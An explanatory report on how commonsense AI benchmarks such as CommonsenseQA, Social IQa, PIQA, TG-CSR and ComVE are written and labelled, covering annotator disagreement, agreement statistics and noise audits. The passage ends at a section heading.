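# How culture and personal habit shape what benchmark authors and annotators count as commonsense

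## How commonsense questions are written and given official answers

Commonsense is the everyday knowledge and judgment that people expect nearly everyone around them to share, such as that a dropped wine glass will probably break, or that someone who spills dinner on the floor will want to clean it up. AI researchers mostly measure a system's commonsense with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with official answers. A system's score is the share of those answers it matches. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) describes the purpose of commonsense benchmarks as assessing how AI systems reason about everyday situations.

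Benchmark developers cannot calculate the answers to commonsense questions as they can for a sum, so they ask annotators, who may be colleagues, volunteers or paid online workers, to label or rate the possible answers. The answer that the benchmark treats as correct is called the gold label. Annotators and developers do not always agree on it. In *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022) disagreed among themselves about how to pack a suitcase and whether wine belongs at a picnic.

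### The main formats

An item is a question and its answer options. The most common format is multiple choice. In one item from *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), the question is where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. The official answer, or gold label, is "waterfall", and any other choice scores zero.

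Santos and colleagues used a true-or-false format instead. In one question, Chloe is planning a three-week trip to Europe with friends, and the reader judges how she felt after removing the French destinations. The reader answers yes or no for each of ten emotions, including "sad", "delighted" and "conflicted", and several can be correct.

The third format asks annotators to rate every option. A plausibility rating is a score for how likely or fitting one answer is, and Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, used a scale that runs from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely). They took existing multiple-choice items apart and showed each annotator only one option per question, so that the options could not influence one another. In one item, Ash retakes a failed test and does well,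 and the question is how Ash will feel. Five people rated each option:

| Option | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" ranks highest, but it is not the gold label. Ash could easily feel all three. Two annotators who imagine Ash the same way might therefore pick different options in the multiple-choice version, because it allows only one.

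### Three older benchmarks still in use

CommonsenseQA has 12,247 questions, each with five options, about topics such as where things are and what causes what. When Talmor and colleagues had five people vote on each of 100 questions, the answer with the most votes matched the official answer 88.9% of the time.

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social IQa benchmark, which has about 38,000 three-option questions about the motives, feelings and next steps of people in short social scenes. Human accuracy was 87% on one sample of 900 questions and 84% on another.

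*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) pairs a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle, with two solutions, and the system must pick the more sensible one. Human accuracy, based on the majority vote of annotators who had first passed a qualifying test, was about 95%.

The best system that Talmor and colleagues tried in 2018 scored 55.9% on CommonsenseQA. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Duan, Lin and colleagues tested current models on 200 of the benchmark's questions. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both scored 86.5% with reasoning off, and Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, scored 90.5% with reasoning on. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of four or five points either way, so these systems are roughly level with the human figure.

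In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, scored 86.4% on PIQA. When they deleted the goal and left only the two solutions, the model still scored 77.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of its success evidently came from something other than matching a solution to a goal.

In 2024, the best of nine models that Palta and colleagues tested matched the gold label on 87.0% of a sample from Social IQa, compared with 89.1% for people. Earlier tests had shown a much wider gap. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) attributes much of that gap to how the models were tested, since scores rose by up to 24% when models could see all the options together, as human test-takers do.

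Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, still count Social IQa and PIQA among the widely used commonsense benchmarks, but they are sceptical about what the scores measure. Across 23 models, commonsense scores consistently predicted performance on only a few related tasks, such as reasoning about other people's false beliefs. Once systems do about as well as people, further gains increasingly depend on items where some people do not choose the gold label.

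### From an idea to a gold label

Developers usually build commonsense questions from existing resources. Talmor and colleagues drew on ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Sap and colleagues used ATOMIC, a collection of 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. Both resources already reflect particular people's ideas of what normally goes together.

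Bisk and colleagues at first let question writers think up tasks and tools freely, but the writers kept choosing kitchen and garage items such as forks, knives, hammers and drills. To get more variety, they showed each writer a project from Instructables, a website where hobbyists explain how to build and cook things. This brought in a much wider range of objects, but it also tied the questions to what the users of one website like to make.

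Next, someone writes the question. For CommonsenseQA, a paid online worker saw a concept such as "river" with three related ones, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and wrote three questions, each meant to fit only one of the three. Of the 122 people who wrote questions, ten wrote more than 85% of the set, so the benchmark largely reflects what those ten found obvious. One question reads "Where may you be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop?" Its gold label is "iowa", and "town" counts as wrong. Talmor and colleagues list it among the items whose right answer is more specific than a wrong option. The question also seems to depend on an association between Iowa and pork that a reader in Manchester or Manila is unlikely to have.

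The wrong options need as much care as the question, because they should be hard for a machine to rule out but easy for a person. Sap and colleagues produced them by showing workers the same scene with a different question and reusing the replies. In one scene, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. "Have slippery hands" is a good answer to what happened before the spill, so it can serve as a wrong answer here. For PIQA, writers used a "trick" to turn their own correct solution into a wrong one, sometimes by changing a single word.

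Bisk and colleagues acknowledge that in some PIQA pairs both solutions may be technically correct, and that the gold label then goes to the more convenient one. In one pair, the goal is to make sure that all the clocks in a house are accurate. The first solution has one person shout out the time from a solar clock while another checks the indoor clocks, and the second replaces the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Few people would argue over this example, but convenience depends on what a household owns and is used to, so a writer's own habits can settle the answer.

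*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) borrows 19 rules for good multiple-choice questions from education research. Two of them are that a question should have one right answer and that its wrong options should be plausible. These two rules are compatible in a chemistry exam, but they conflict in everyday questions, because making a wrong option more plausible may also increase the number of reasonable people who prefer it.

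Then come annotation and aggregation, the step that turns several people's answers into one. The rules differ a good deal:

- For CommonsenseQA, two workers checked each question, and it stayed in if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This removed 15% of the questions. A question that half of its checkers got "wrong" could survive.
- For Social IQa, three workers answered each training question, and five more checked the questions reserved for testing. The majority set the gold label, and questions without a majority dropped out. A vote of three to two produces the same gold label as a vote of five to nil.
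- Santos and colleagues had annotators rate each option from 1 (bad fit) to 4 (very good fit) and averaged the results. In converting ratings to labels they counted 3 and 4 as yes and 1 and 2 as no. A rating of 2 meant "not sure", so an annotator's doubt counted as a no.
- For PIQA, the developers removed items with low agreement. Often these needed specialist knowledge, such as woodworking terms, which the developers did not regard as commonsense.

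The PIQA rule is sensible for woodworking questions, but the same filter would also remove a question that everyone in one region can answer and hardly anyone elsewhere can. Nobody looking at the finished benchmark would know that the question had been there. Other developers may not check their questions at all. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% report no quality control.

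### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which annotators give the same answer. It can mislead badly when one answer is much commoner than the other, because people who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time without thinking alike. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

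The chance figure is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators answer ten yes-or-no items and disagree on two. Their agreement is 80%, and their observed disagreement is 0.20. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Mixed answers | Nearly all yes |
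|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 4 items | 8 items |
| Both say no | 4 items | 0 items |
| They disagree | 2 items | 2 items |
| Labels in the pool | 10 yes, 10 no | 18 yes, 2 no |
| Expected disagreement | 0.526 | 0.189 |
| Alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The expected disagreement is 2 × 10 × 10 ÷ (20 × 19) for the first column and 2 × 18 × 2 ÷ (20 × 19) for the second. In the second column the annotators never agree on a no, and alpha is slightly below zero despite their shared yeses. For ratings, developers can use versions of alpha that count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

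When annotators in a study by Palta and colleagues rated answer options one at a time, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.64 on CommonsenseQA and 0.46 on Social IQa. When they saw the whole item and picked the best option, alpha was 0.71 on CommonsenseQA and 0.66 on Social IQa. Agreement was lower on Social IQa both times, and the researchers suspect that social situations are harder to judge than the kind of facts in ConceptNet. Alpha can't settle this, because it measures how much annotators differ but not why.

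### Why annotators disagree

There are at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Some official answers are mistakes by the person who wrote or labelled the item. Chizhov and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis found widespread quality problems across more than 100 commonsense benchmarks. They also audited HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, by running all 10,042 public validation items through a language model. The model classified 1.1% of the items as having an official answer that was not the best option, and 8.0% as having several correct options. *VarBench* (2024) lists 29 doubtful items in CommonsenseQA, including one that asks who a police officer is likely to work for. The official answer is "city", even though "who" leads the reader to expect a person.

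Another reason is that some questions are ambiguous, so a careful person can answer them only by assuming something the writer left out. *VarBench* also lists the question "What must someone do before they shop?", for which "get money" is marked right and "bring cash" is marked wrong. The answer depends on whether the shopper has no money or has cash at home. Ambiguity is a particular problem in questions about custom. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed 5.3% of the items. In ArabCulture, one of those sets, the most common fault was an ambiguous or underspecified question. The audit covered only items that at least one strong model had got wrong, so it would have missed faulty items that every model answered as expected.

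The last reason is a real difference in what people know or do. Both annotators read the question the same way and pay attention, but they give different answers because they live differently.

Existing audits are not well suited to detecting this. In 22.4% of the items that Palta and colleagues sampled from each benchmark, the option with the highest plausibility rating was not the gold label. They inspected these items by hand and found mostly ambiguity and poor fit between question and options. But all their categories described faults in the item, except "no prominent issue", which they attributed to noise in the ratings. They had no separate category for sound questions that people answer differently because of their upbringing. All their annotators were also based in the United States, as they point out, so differences between countries could hardly show up.

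In principle, asking again can separate slips, ambiguity and real differences. A slip should disappear when the same person looks at the question again. Ambiguity should shrink when the writer adds the missing detail, such as that the shopper's wallet is empty. A real difference should remain after both steps.

Cultural disagreement can be hard to distinguish from ambiguity in a question. People from different countries may give different answers, confidently and consistently, when asked whether dinner guests should remove their shoes at the door. If the question adds "in Tokyo", most of them will probably agree, which makes the original question seem ambiguous because it didn't name a place. Whether it was ambiguous depends on whom the writer expected to share the answer. Naming a place will not resolve differences in personal habit, such as the order in which two neighbors pack their suitcases.

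## The suitcase and the picnic: what one team of developers reported

The disputes over suitcases and wine arose while researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Southern California were building a small benchmark called Theoretically-Grounded Commonsense Reasoning (TG-CSR). DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work. The developers wrote the questions and had people from their own institutions label them. They also published a short account of the disputes.

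### Four situations and nine categories

Santos and colleagues built TG-CSR around four contexts: a vacation abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a dental cleaning. Each has a short background story. In the camping story, Fred and Linda want to spend about a week hiking in New Hampshire in August. Fred camped a few times as a child, Linda never has, and Fred's brother is lending them a small tent.

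The questions in each context fall into nine categories: time, space, physical entities, values and quantities, activities, goals, scheduling, world states and emotions. The categories come from a theory by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who collected planning strategies from ten domains, found 988 concepts common to all ten, and grouped them into 48 areas. The developers wanted a benchmark that could show which parts of commonsense a system handles well, and they thought earlier benchmarks were too loosely put together for that.

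The developers of TG-CSR chose some of its categories based on an earlier experiment. In *An experimental study measuring human annotator categorization agreement on commonsense sentences* (Santos, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2021), five annotators scored how well each of eight categories fitted each of 200 true-or-false sentences. They mostly agreed about time, space and events, but disagreed a good deal about physical entities, sets, and "classes and instances". The developers cite high agreement in this experiment as their reason for including physical entities, the category that covers things to pack and things to eat. This reason is hard to reconcile with the annotators' disagreement about that category.

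In *TG-CSR* (2023), Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues give a time question from each context, paraphrased here with two of its options:

| Context | Question | Two of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation abroad | How long is it reasonable to spend outside the hotel? | 1 to 2 hours; around two-thirds of the day |
| Camping | How long does a small tent take to set up? | 1 hour; 12 hours |
| Bad weather | How far ahead do forecasters usually issue a hurricane warning? | 10 days; 1 day |
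| Dental cleaning | Mary had her first cleaning in January. When should she book the next two? | March; December |

The answer to the tent question is close to a plain fact about tents. The answer to the hotel question depends more on what sort of vacation a person enjoys, and the dental question assumes regular cleanings, which not everyone gets.

For each category in a context, the developers wrote two to five questions and a list of 8 to 12 answer options. At first every question had its own options, but the developers later merged these into one list per category, so annotators judged every question against every option in its category. This produced some odd pairs. For a camping question about the best place to carry a water bottle on a hike, the options include "in a backpack", "in a coat pocket" and "1000 feet". The vacation set, which came out first, has 331 question-option pairs,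 and the four sets together have 1,192.

### How six people's ratings became official answers

Six annotators, all from the organisations running the project, supplied the labels. According to Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, three were PhD students and three were researchers involved in the study. The annotators worked separately, each with a spreadsheet that replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "QuestionTab1", so that a word like "time" would not influence them.

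Annotators rated each pairing on a scale from 1 to 4, which the developers later reduced to yes or no. The scale has no rating for "it depends who is coming", so an annotator who thinks wine suits some picnics and not others has to choose between a 2 ("not sure"), which becomes a no, and a 3 ("good fit"), which becomes a yes.

The team's papers give different accounts of how the ratings were pooled. In 2022 the team wrote that they averaged them. In the 2023 data paper, Santos and colleagues describe converting each rating to yes or no and then taking the most common label. The two methods can give different answers. If four of six annotators rate "wine" a 3 and two rate it a 1, the average is 2.3, which is closer to "not sure" than to "good fit", but the vote is four to two for yes. The data paper gives no rule for a three-to-three tie.

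### Packing, wine and the questions that disappeared

While writing questions about how to pack a suitcase, Santos and colleagues found that they preferred different items and packed them in different orders. People also disagreed on a question about bringing food to a picnic. They differed over which foods and drinks were good examples of a commonsense choice, and some thought bringing wine was questionable.

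In the second version of the paper, from July 2022, the developers added a footnote about the wine, noting that drinking alcohol in open public places such as parks is usually illegal in the United States and many other countries. The law is a reasonable ground for objecting to wine, but someone might also object because children will be there, because the driver shouldn't drink, or because nobody in their family drinks. All of these people would give "wine" a low rating, but a note that the park allows alcohol would change the minds of only those worried about the law.

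Before release, the team removed any pairing of question and answer they could not agree on. They do not report how many they removed, or whether the wine item was one of them. Dropping 10 pairings from the vacation set would have removed about 3% of what they had drafted, and dropping 100 would have removed about 23%. Even an exact count would miss the disputes that somebody won by argument, because those items stayed in.

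Kejriwal and colleagues give one figure for removals, and it covers only the rewriting of the vacation set as true-or-false statements. They left out five statements that had become too ambiguous in the new form.

### The explanation by age, sex and culture

The developers assumed that the source of their differences over the suitcase was "likely associated with" their own age, sex and cultural background. They did not test this, and readers cannot test it either, because neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 data paper gives these details for any developer or annotator.

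The guess is plausible, since people learn to pack from their parents and clothes differ by sex and climate, but personal experience could explain the differences just as well. Someone who flies every week for work probably packs differently from a colleague of the same age, sex and nationality who travels once a year. Someone whose shampoo once burst over their shirts may have packed liquids separately ever since. A person's age, sex and country would do little to predict such habits.

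A group this small could not have settled the matter even with full personal details. Suppose two of six people object to wine, and both are women over fifty who grew up in the same country. The reason might be their age, sex or upbringing, or something else they have in common. To tell which, researchers would need many more people, including older and younger men and women from each background.

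The account is still good evidence that such disputes happen. The developers were presenting a new benchmark and had little to gain from admitting that they could not agree on parts of it. The people involved all worked or studied at American research institutions, yet they still disagreed about luggage. The suitcase and the picnic are two examples the developers chose to mention, and without a count of disputed items nobody can tell how common such disputes were.

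### Disputes about the answer and disputes about the question

"Wine is questionable" can mean that wine is a bad thing to bring, or that the question doesn't belong in a test of commonsense because what people drink is a matter of taste. Santos and colleagues conflate the two meanings. They introduce the disputes as differences over "what is (or is not) considered to be commonsense", but their examples are about what to pack and what to drink.

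In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 people who work on language technology and reviewed the papers behind the benchmarks those people mentioned most. Their taxonomy distinguishes disagreement over what a task is from disagreement over how a benchmark measures it. The first kind includes disputes about which outputs are correct and about "essentially contested" concepts, which people generally recognise as important but picture differently. The paper describes commonsense knowledge as unclear and inconsistently understood.

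Suppose that three developers are discussing whether "wine" should count as a good answer to the picnic question:

- Ana thinks that wine is a poor choice for a picnic. She disputes the correct answer.
- Ben takes wine to every picnic, but he thinks that this is only his taste and that a commonsense benchmark shouldn't ask about it. He disputes what commonsense covers.
- Carla accepts the question and thinks that wine is probably fine, but she objects to recording her hesitant 3 as a flat yes. She disputes the measurement.

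Asking more people to rate "wine" would show how many agree with Ana, but it would not reveal Ben's objection, because he would rate it highly. To find people like Ben, researchers have to ask separately whether the question is a matter of commonsense. Removing the item satisfies both Ana and Ben but leaves no record of which objection led to it.

Subramonian and colleagues concede that the line between their two main types is often blurry, because it is hard to know whether two people understand a task the same way. The TG-CSR ratings have this problem. A 2 for "wine" could come from someone who doesn't know whether wine suits a picnic, or from someone who doesn't think the question has a right answer.

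The 2021 sorting experiment by Santos and colleagues shows that people can agree on an answer but disagree about what kind of knowledge it requires. One of the sentences was "Stabbing someone typically expresses love", which is plainly false. Cyc, the organisation that published the sentences, reported that people answered all 200 correctly, but the experiment's five annotators could not agree on which category this one belonged to.

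The TG-CSR developers had similar arguments about their categories. An answer to a question about when to do something could be a clock time, such as 10:00 AM, or another activity, such as "after eating breakfast", and they discussed at length whether such questions belonged under time, activities or scheduling. They finally adopted the rule that the type of answer decides the category. They had no comparable rule for wine, but they suspected that commonsense exists at a more general level, so that "a drink" would be a better option than "a soda".

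### An 80% human score and a correlation above 0.9

The developers also measured how well people agreed on the items that survived. They used F1, a score that counts only agreement on yes. For two sets of labels, the formula is

F1 = 2 × (pairings that both mark yes) ÷ (yeses in the first set + yeses in the second set)

Santos and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the most common label among the others, then averaged the results. The human score was 80.5% on the whole vacation set and 79.9% on the part reserved for testing, where random guessing scored 35%. They also reported a correlation between annotators above 0.9, and took both the score and the correlation as signs of high agreement.

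In 2022, anonymous reviewers for the Semantic Web journal examined these numbers in *A Theoretically-Grounded Benchmark for the Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, a version of the paper that the journal rejected. One reviewer called it odd that the team treated the single annotator's labels as the truth and the majority's as the prediction, when the usual practice is the reverse. Swapping the two sets of labels does not change the F1 score.

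The same reviewer asked what the correlation measured, and whether the team had computed it before or after reducing the ratings to yes or no. This is a better question, because a correlation above 0.9 looks too high to go with an F1 of 80%. The two are compatible if the correlation comes from the original ratings. Here is an invented example with two annotators and ten options:

| | Four options | Two options | Four options |
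|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator's rating | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second annotator's rating | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| First annotator's label | yes | yes | no |
| Second annotator's label | yes | no | no |

The two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so their correlation is 0.96. The first annotator has six yeses and the second has four, all shared with the first, so F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 4), or 80%. F1 is below 100% only because the first annotator rated two options "good fit" that the second rated "not sure". A correlation above 0.9 on the yes-or-no labels would normally go with an F1 of about 90% or more, so the team most likely used the original ratings to compute the correlation.

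F1 also gives no credit when both annotators reject an option. If the list in the example had ten more options as implausible as "1000 feet" for the water bottle, and both annotators rated them all 1, their simple agreement would rise from 80% to 90% while F1 stayed at 80%. This probably helps explain why Kejriwal and colleagues, who also counted shared rejections, found that a single annotator typically matched the majority of the others more than 85% of the time across the four contexts. For the same reason, the 80.5% is not directly comparable with the human scores of 84% to 95% on Social IQa and PIQA, which are simple percentages of correct answers.

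The reviewer thought 80% agreement was low for a commonsense benchmark with such detailed guidelines, but became more sympathetic on reaching the passage about wine and suitcases. The reviewer advised the team to mention cultural influence earlier so that readers would not doubt the claim of high agreement. The claim would then rely heavily on an explanation that nobody had tested. As the invented example shows, a score of 80% can also arise when one annotator is slightly more hesitant than another.

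The score may also make the team's original questions look better than they were, because it excludes every item the team could not agree on. In 2023 the team released the six annotators' individual labels under the letters A to F, with no personal details. Other researchers can count the remaining disagreements and see which questions cause them, as Kejriwal and colleagues did in their audit, but they cannot link those disagreements to the annotators' age, sex or background.

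## Labelling the same questions again: how much annotators differ

The suitcase and the picnic are two disputes that one team chose to mention. Researchers can measure how common such disputes are by asking several people the same questions separately and counting how often their answers differ. Kejriwal and colleagues did this for TG-CSR and a second benchmark, ComVE, and called it a noise audit.

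The idea comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. By noise they mean differences between judgments that should be identical, such as the sentences that two judges would give the same defendant. The term fits court sentences better than questions about picnics or wine. A defendant can fairly expect the same sentence from any judge, but people can reasonably disagree about wine. The audit counts both honest differences of taste and careless clicks as noise.

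| | TG-CSR | ComVE |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Six people from the two research groups | 244 paid online workers |
| Prompts | 2,379 | 2,000 |
| Labels per prompt | Six | Five |
| Possible answers | A rating from 1 to 4, or true/false | Plausible or implausible |

A prompt is a single item to judge, such as a question paired with one answer option. The TG-CSR annotators judged almost all the material twice, once by rating options and once by marking statements made from the same options as true or false. They spent 15 to 35 minutes on each set of 224 to 340 prompts, or roughly three to nine seconds per prompt. At that pace, some of the differences in their labels are probably accidental.

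In the original ComVE task (2020), a system sees two similar sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and picks the more plausible one. The online workers saw each sentence on its own, so they had to decide for themselves how strange a sentence must be to count as implausible.

### Level, pattern and system noise

Kejriwal and colleagues put the labels in a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their measures use the standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average. The SD is zero when the numbers are all the same.

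level noise = SD of the annotators' average labels

pattern noise = SD of the prompts' average labels

(system noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)² + residual

System noise is the SD of all the labels in the grid, and the residual is whatever the other two terms leave over. Here is an invented grid in which three annotators judge four things to bring to a picnic:

| | Blanket | Wine | Radio | Hammer | Average |
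|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second annotator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Third annotator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| SD | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | |

The first two annotators say yes equally often but disagree on the wine and radio questions. The third says yes more often. Level noise, the SD of the three row averages, is 0.12. Pattern noise, the SD of the four column averages, is 0.36. System noise is 0.49. Subtracting the squares of level and pattern noise from the square of system noise leaves a residual variance of 0.243 − 0.014 − 0.132 = 0.097.

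Most of that 0.36 comes from the blanket and the hammer, on which everyone agrees. Kejriwal and colleagues recognise the problem. If all annotators agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, pattern noise is 0.49 without a single disagreement. They therefore add another version:

modified pattern noise = SD of the prompts' SDs

The modified pattern noise in the grid is 0.24. It would be zero if everyone agreed on everything, but also if every prompt were equally disputed. For example, removing the blanket and the hammer leaves only disputed prompts, yet the modified pattern noise falls to zero because wine and the radio have the same SD. The researchers concede that their measure stays low when disagreement is uniform, and say that the residual would then be large.

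The residual is the better measure in other cases too. It is the disagreement left after allowing for how readily each person says yes, and the book counts it as part of pattern noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, an article about the book, describes pattern noise as variability in individuals' responses to specific cases, such as when insurance underwriters recommend different prices for the same policy. In the picnic grid, the residual makes up seven-eighths of the disagreement, and squared level noise makes up the rest.

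To measure total unwanted variation, Kejriwal and colleagues add squared modified pattern noise to those two terms. This counts some of the disagreement twice, so their modified system noise is too high.

### Six colleagues and their 2,379 prompts

The first two columns of figures below come from the audit, and the other two are derived from its published results. The square root puts the residual on the same scale as the other measures.

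| Context and format | Level noise | Modified pattern noise | Square root of residual | Chance that two annotators differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation, ratings | 0.035 | 0.224 | 0.251 | 15% |
| Camping, ratings | 0.064 | 0.225 | 0.243 | 15% |
| Bad weather, ratings | 0.162 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 18% |
| Dental cleaning, ratings | 0.066 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 19% |
| Vacation, true/false | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.252 | 16% |
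| Camping, true/false | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.246 | 15% |
| Bad weather, true/false | 0.051 | 0.223 | 0.246 | 15% |
| Dental cleaning, true/false | 0.024 | 0.228 | 0.262 | 17% |

Pattern noise is larger than level noise in every set, whether it is measured by the modified measure or the residual. On the same scale, the residual is about four to twelve times the level noise in seven of the eight sets. The paper describes the two as roughly equal, but that compares a squared number with an unsquared one.

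Differences in how readily people say yes therefore explain only about 1% to 6% of the disagreement in those seven sets. They explain only about 2% in the vacation set, where annotators mostly differed on individual prompts, so the 80% human score there cannot be mainly due to some annotators being generally more hesitant than others.

The exception is bad weather in the rating format, where level differences account for about a third of the disagreement. When the same people judged the same material as true or false, level noise fell from 0.162 to 0.051. The rating format counted "not sure" as no, so an annotator who chose it often would have many noes, while the true-or-false format had no such option. Kahneman and his co-authors also expected simpler scales to produce less noise, but on the vacation set level noise rose slightly in the true-or-false format.

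Overall, two annotators picked at random would disagree on between 15% and 19% of the prompts, and Krippendorff's alpha is between 0.61 and 0.68. The annotators were colleagues, and the team had already removed the pairings it could not agree on. Strangers answering new questions would probably have disagreed more.

### 2,000 sentences and a dog that plays volleyball

The online workers were about as divided as the six colleagues. All five agreed on 1,249 of the 2,000 ComVE sentences, split four to one on 497, and split three to two on 254. Two workers who judged the same sentence would disagree about 18% of the time.

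Careless clicking could explain part of this. Suppose every sentence has an obvious answer and each label has a 9% chance of being a slip. This would produce the observed number of unanimous sentences, but not the observed mix of splits:

| Split among five workers | Sentences | Expected from slips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 1,249 |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 617 |
| 3 to 2 | 254 | 134 |

There are nearly twice as many three-to-two splits as there would be if slips were the only cause and were equally likely on every sentence. Either some sentences are more disputed than others, or slips are more common on some kinds of sentence. For example, if annotators tended to say "plausible" when in doubt, their slips would be concentrated in the implausible half of the benchmark.

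Kejriwal and colleagues give "a dog plays volleyball" as an example of a disputed sentence. They suggest that athletic people who have dogs may find it plausible while others do not, but this is a guess, because they had very little information about the workers. The sentence is also ambiguous. Two dog owners could disagree because one takes "plays volleyball" to mean batting a ball back over a net, which a dog can do with its nose, while the other takes it to mean playing a match, which involves keeping score and rotating positions.

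A benchmark with one official answer can reflect only one view of such sentences. To measure how much this matters, the researchers gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each group and scored its answers first against the workers' majority and then against the labels released with ComVE.

| Split among workers | ChatGPT's score against the majority | ChatGPT's score against the released labels |
|---|---|---|
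| 5 to 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 76% |

Comparing the two sets of labels is still useful, even though the model is long out of date. ChatGPT's answers were the same in both columns, so its score could change only where the labels differed. At least six of the 100 most disputed sentences must therefore have a released label that differs from the workers' majority.

ChatGPT sided with the majority more often than a typical worker did. It agreed with the majority on 70% of the three-to-two sentences, while a worker picked at random from the five would agree on only 60%, even though the worker's own vote helps decide the majority. On the four-to-one sentences, ChatGPT agreed on 90% and a random worker would agree on 80%.

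The effect on the overall score is small. If the samples are typical of their groups, ChatGPT would score about 90.6% on all 2,000 sentences against the majority and 90.4% against the released labels, because the changes nearly cancel out. However, the disputed sentences in the three-to-two group make up only about an eighth of the total but account for roughly 40% of ChatGPT's apparent mistakes against the majority.

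The researchers also warn that annotator disagreement may explain a lead of three to five points between two systems, because most of their human scores have a margin of error of that size. But this margin depends mainly on the number of prompts. A score of 88% on 331 prompts has a margin of about 3.5 points even if nobody disputes any of the labels.

### Rating answers one at a time

The ComVE workers judged sentences without seeing the alternatives. Palta and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They took 125 items each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and collected five plausibility ratings for each of the 1,000 answer options. They also showed people the complete items and asked for the single best answer. Each item received five votes, and five more if no option led by at least two.

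The two methods seem to give conflicting results. In 22.4% of the items, the option with the highest average rating was not the gold label. But when people saw the whole question, the majority chose the gold label in more than 87% of cases. The conflict disappears once the items are divided into those where the top-rated option was the gold label and those where it was not:

| Share of items where the majority chose the gold label | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
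|---|---|---|
| Top-rated option was not the gold label | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Top-rated option was the gold label | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| All items | 89.1% | 87.4% |

People who saw all the options usually chose the gold label, even where the ratings favoured another option. One likely reason is that a small preference can produce a large majority. If everyone finds one answer slightly better than another, all five people will vote for it, but five separate ratings of each answer may be equal or put them in the wrong order.

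Seeing the options also helps people guess what the writer meant. In one Social IQa item, Skylar goes back to check that the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needed to do before this. The options are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good". Annotators who rate each option separately can give all three a low score. If they have to choose, they will look for the least bad option, and several may pick the same one without thinking it a sensible answer.

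When annotators agree on whole questions, they are therefore partly agreeing about how to take a test, which may be why alpha was higher for whole questions than for separate ratings.

People can also agree on an answer because the wrong options make no sense, even if they would disagree about two sensible answers. In their 2025 audit of HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues found that 85.1% of the questions had wrong options with utterly implausible wording. An early language model had written many of these options.

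### What was wrong with the mismatched items

Palta and colleagues read the 28 mismatched items in each benchmark and an equal number of the others. The mismatched items were often ambiguous or had options that did not fit, while most of the others had no noticeable fault.

In one ambiguous item, Robin sees what a mess Aubrey is and changes her into clean clothes. The reader must choose between describing Robin as "a kind caretaker", "like a person who puts in thought" or "a reliable friend". The answer depends on whether Robin is Aubrey's nurse, parent or friend, which isn't given in the item.

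The researchers list one item only as having ill-fitting options. It asks in which regions of a town "you" would have found a dime store, and the options include "old movie" and "past", neither of which is part of a town. But the item also depends on knowing what a dime store is. Dime stores were cheap American shops that were most popular decades ago, so an older American would probably find the question easier than a young person in another country.

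One of the few mismatched items without an obvious fault asks what people are likely to do when an unexpectedly decent outcome occurs. The options include "thank god", "talk to each other", "kill each other" and "hatred". Most people can rule out the last two, but people who pray and people who don't may well differ over whether to choose "thank god" or "talk to each other".

### How much five raters can produce by chance

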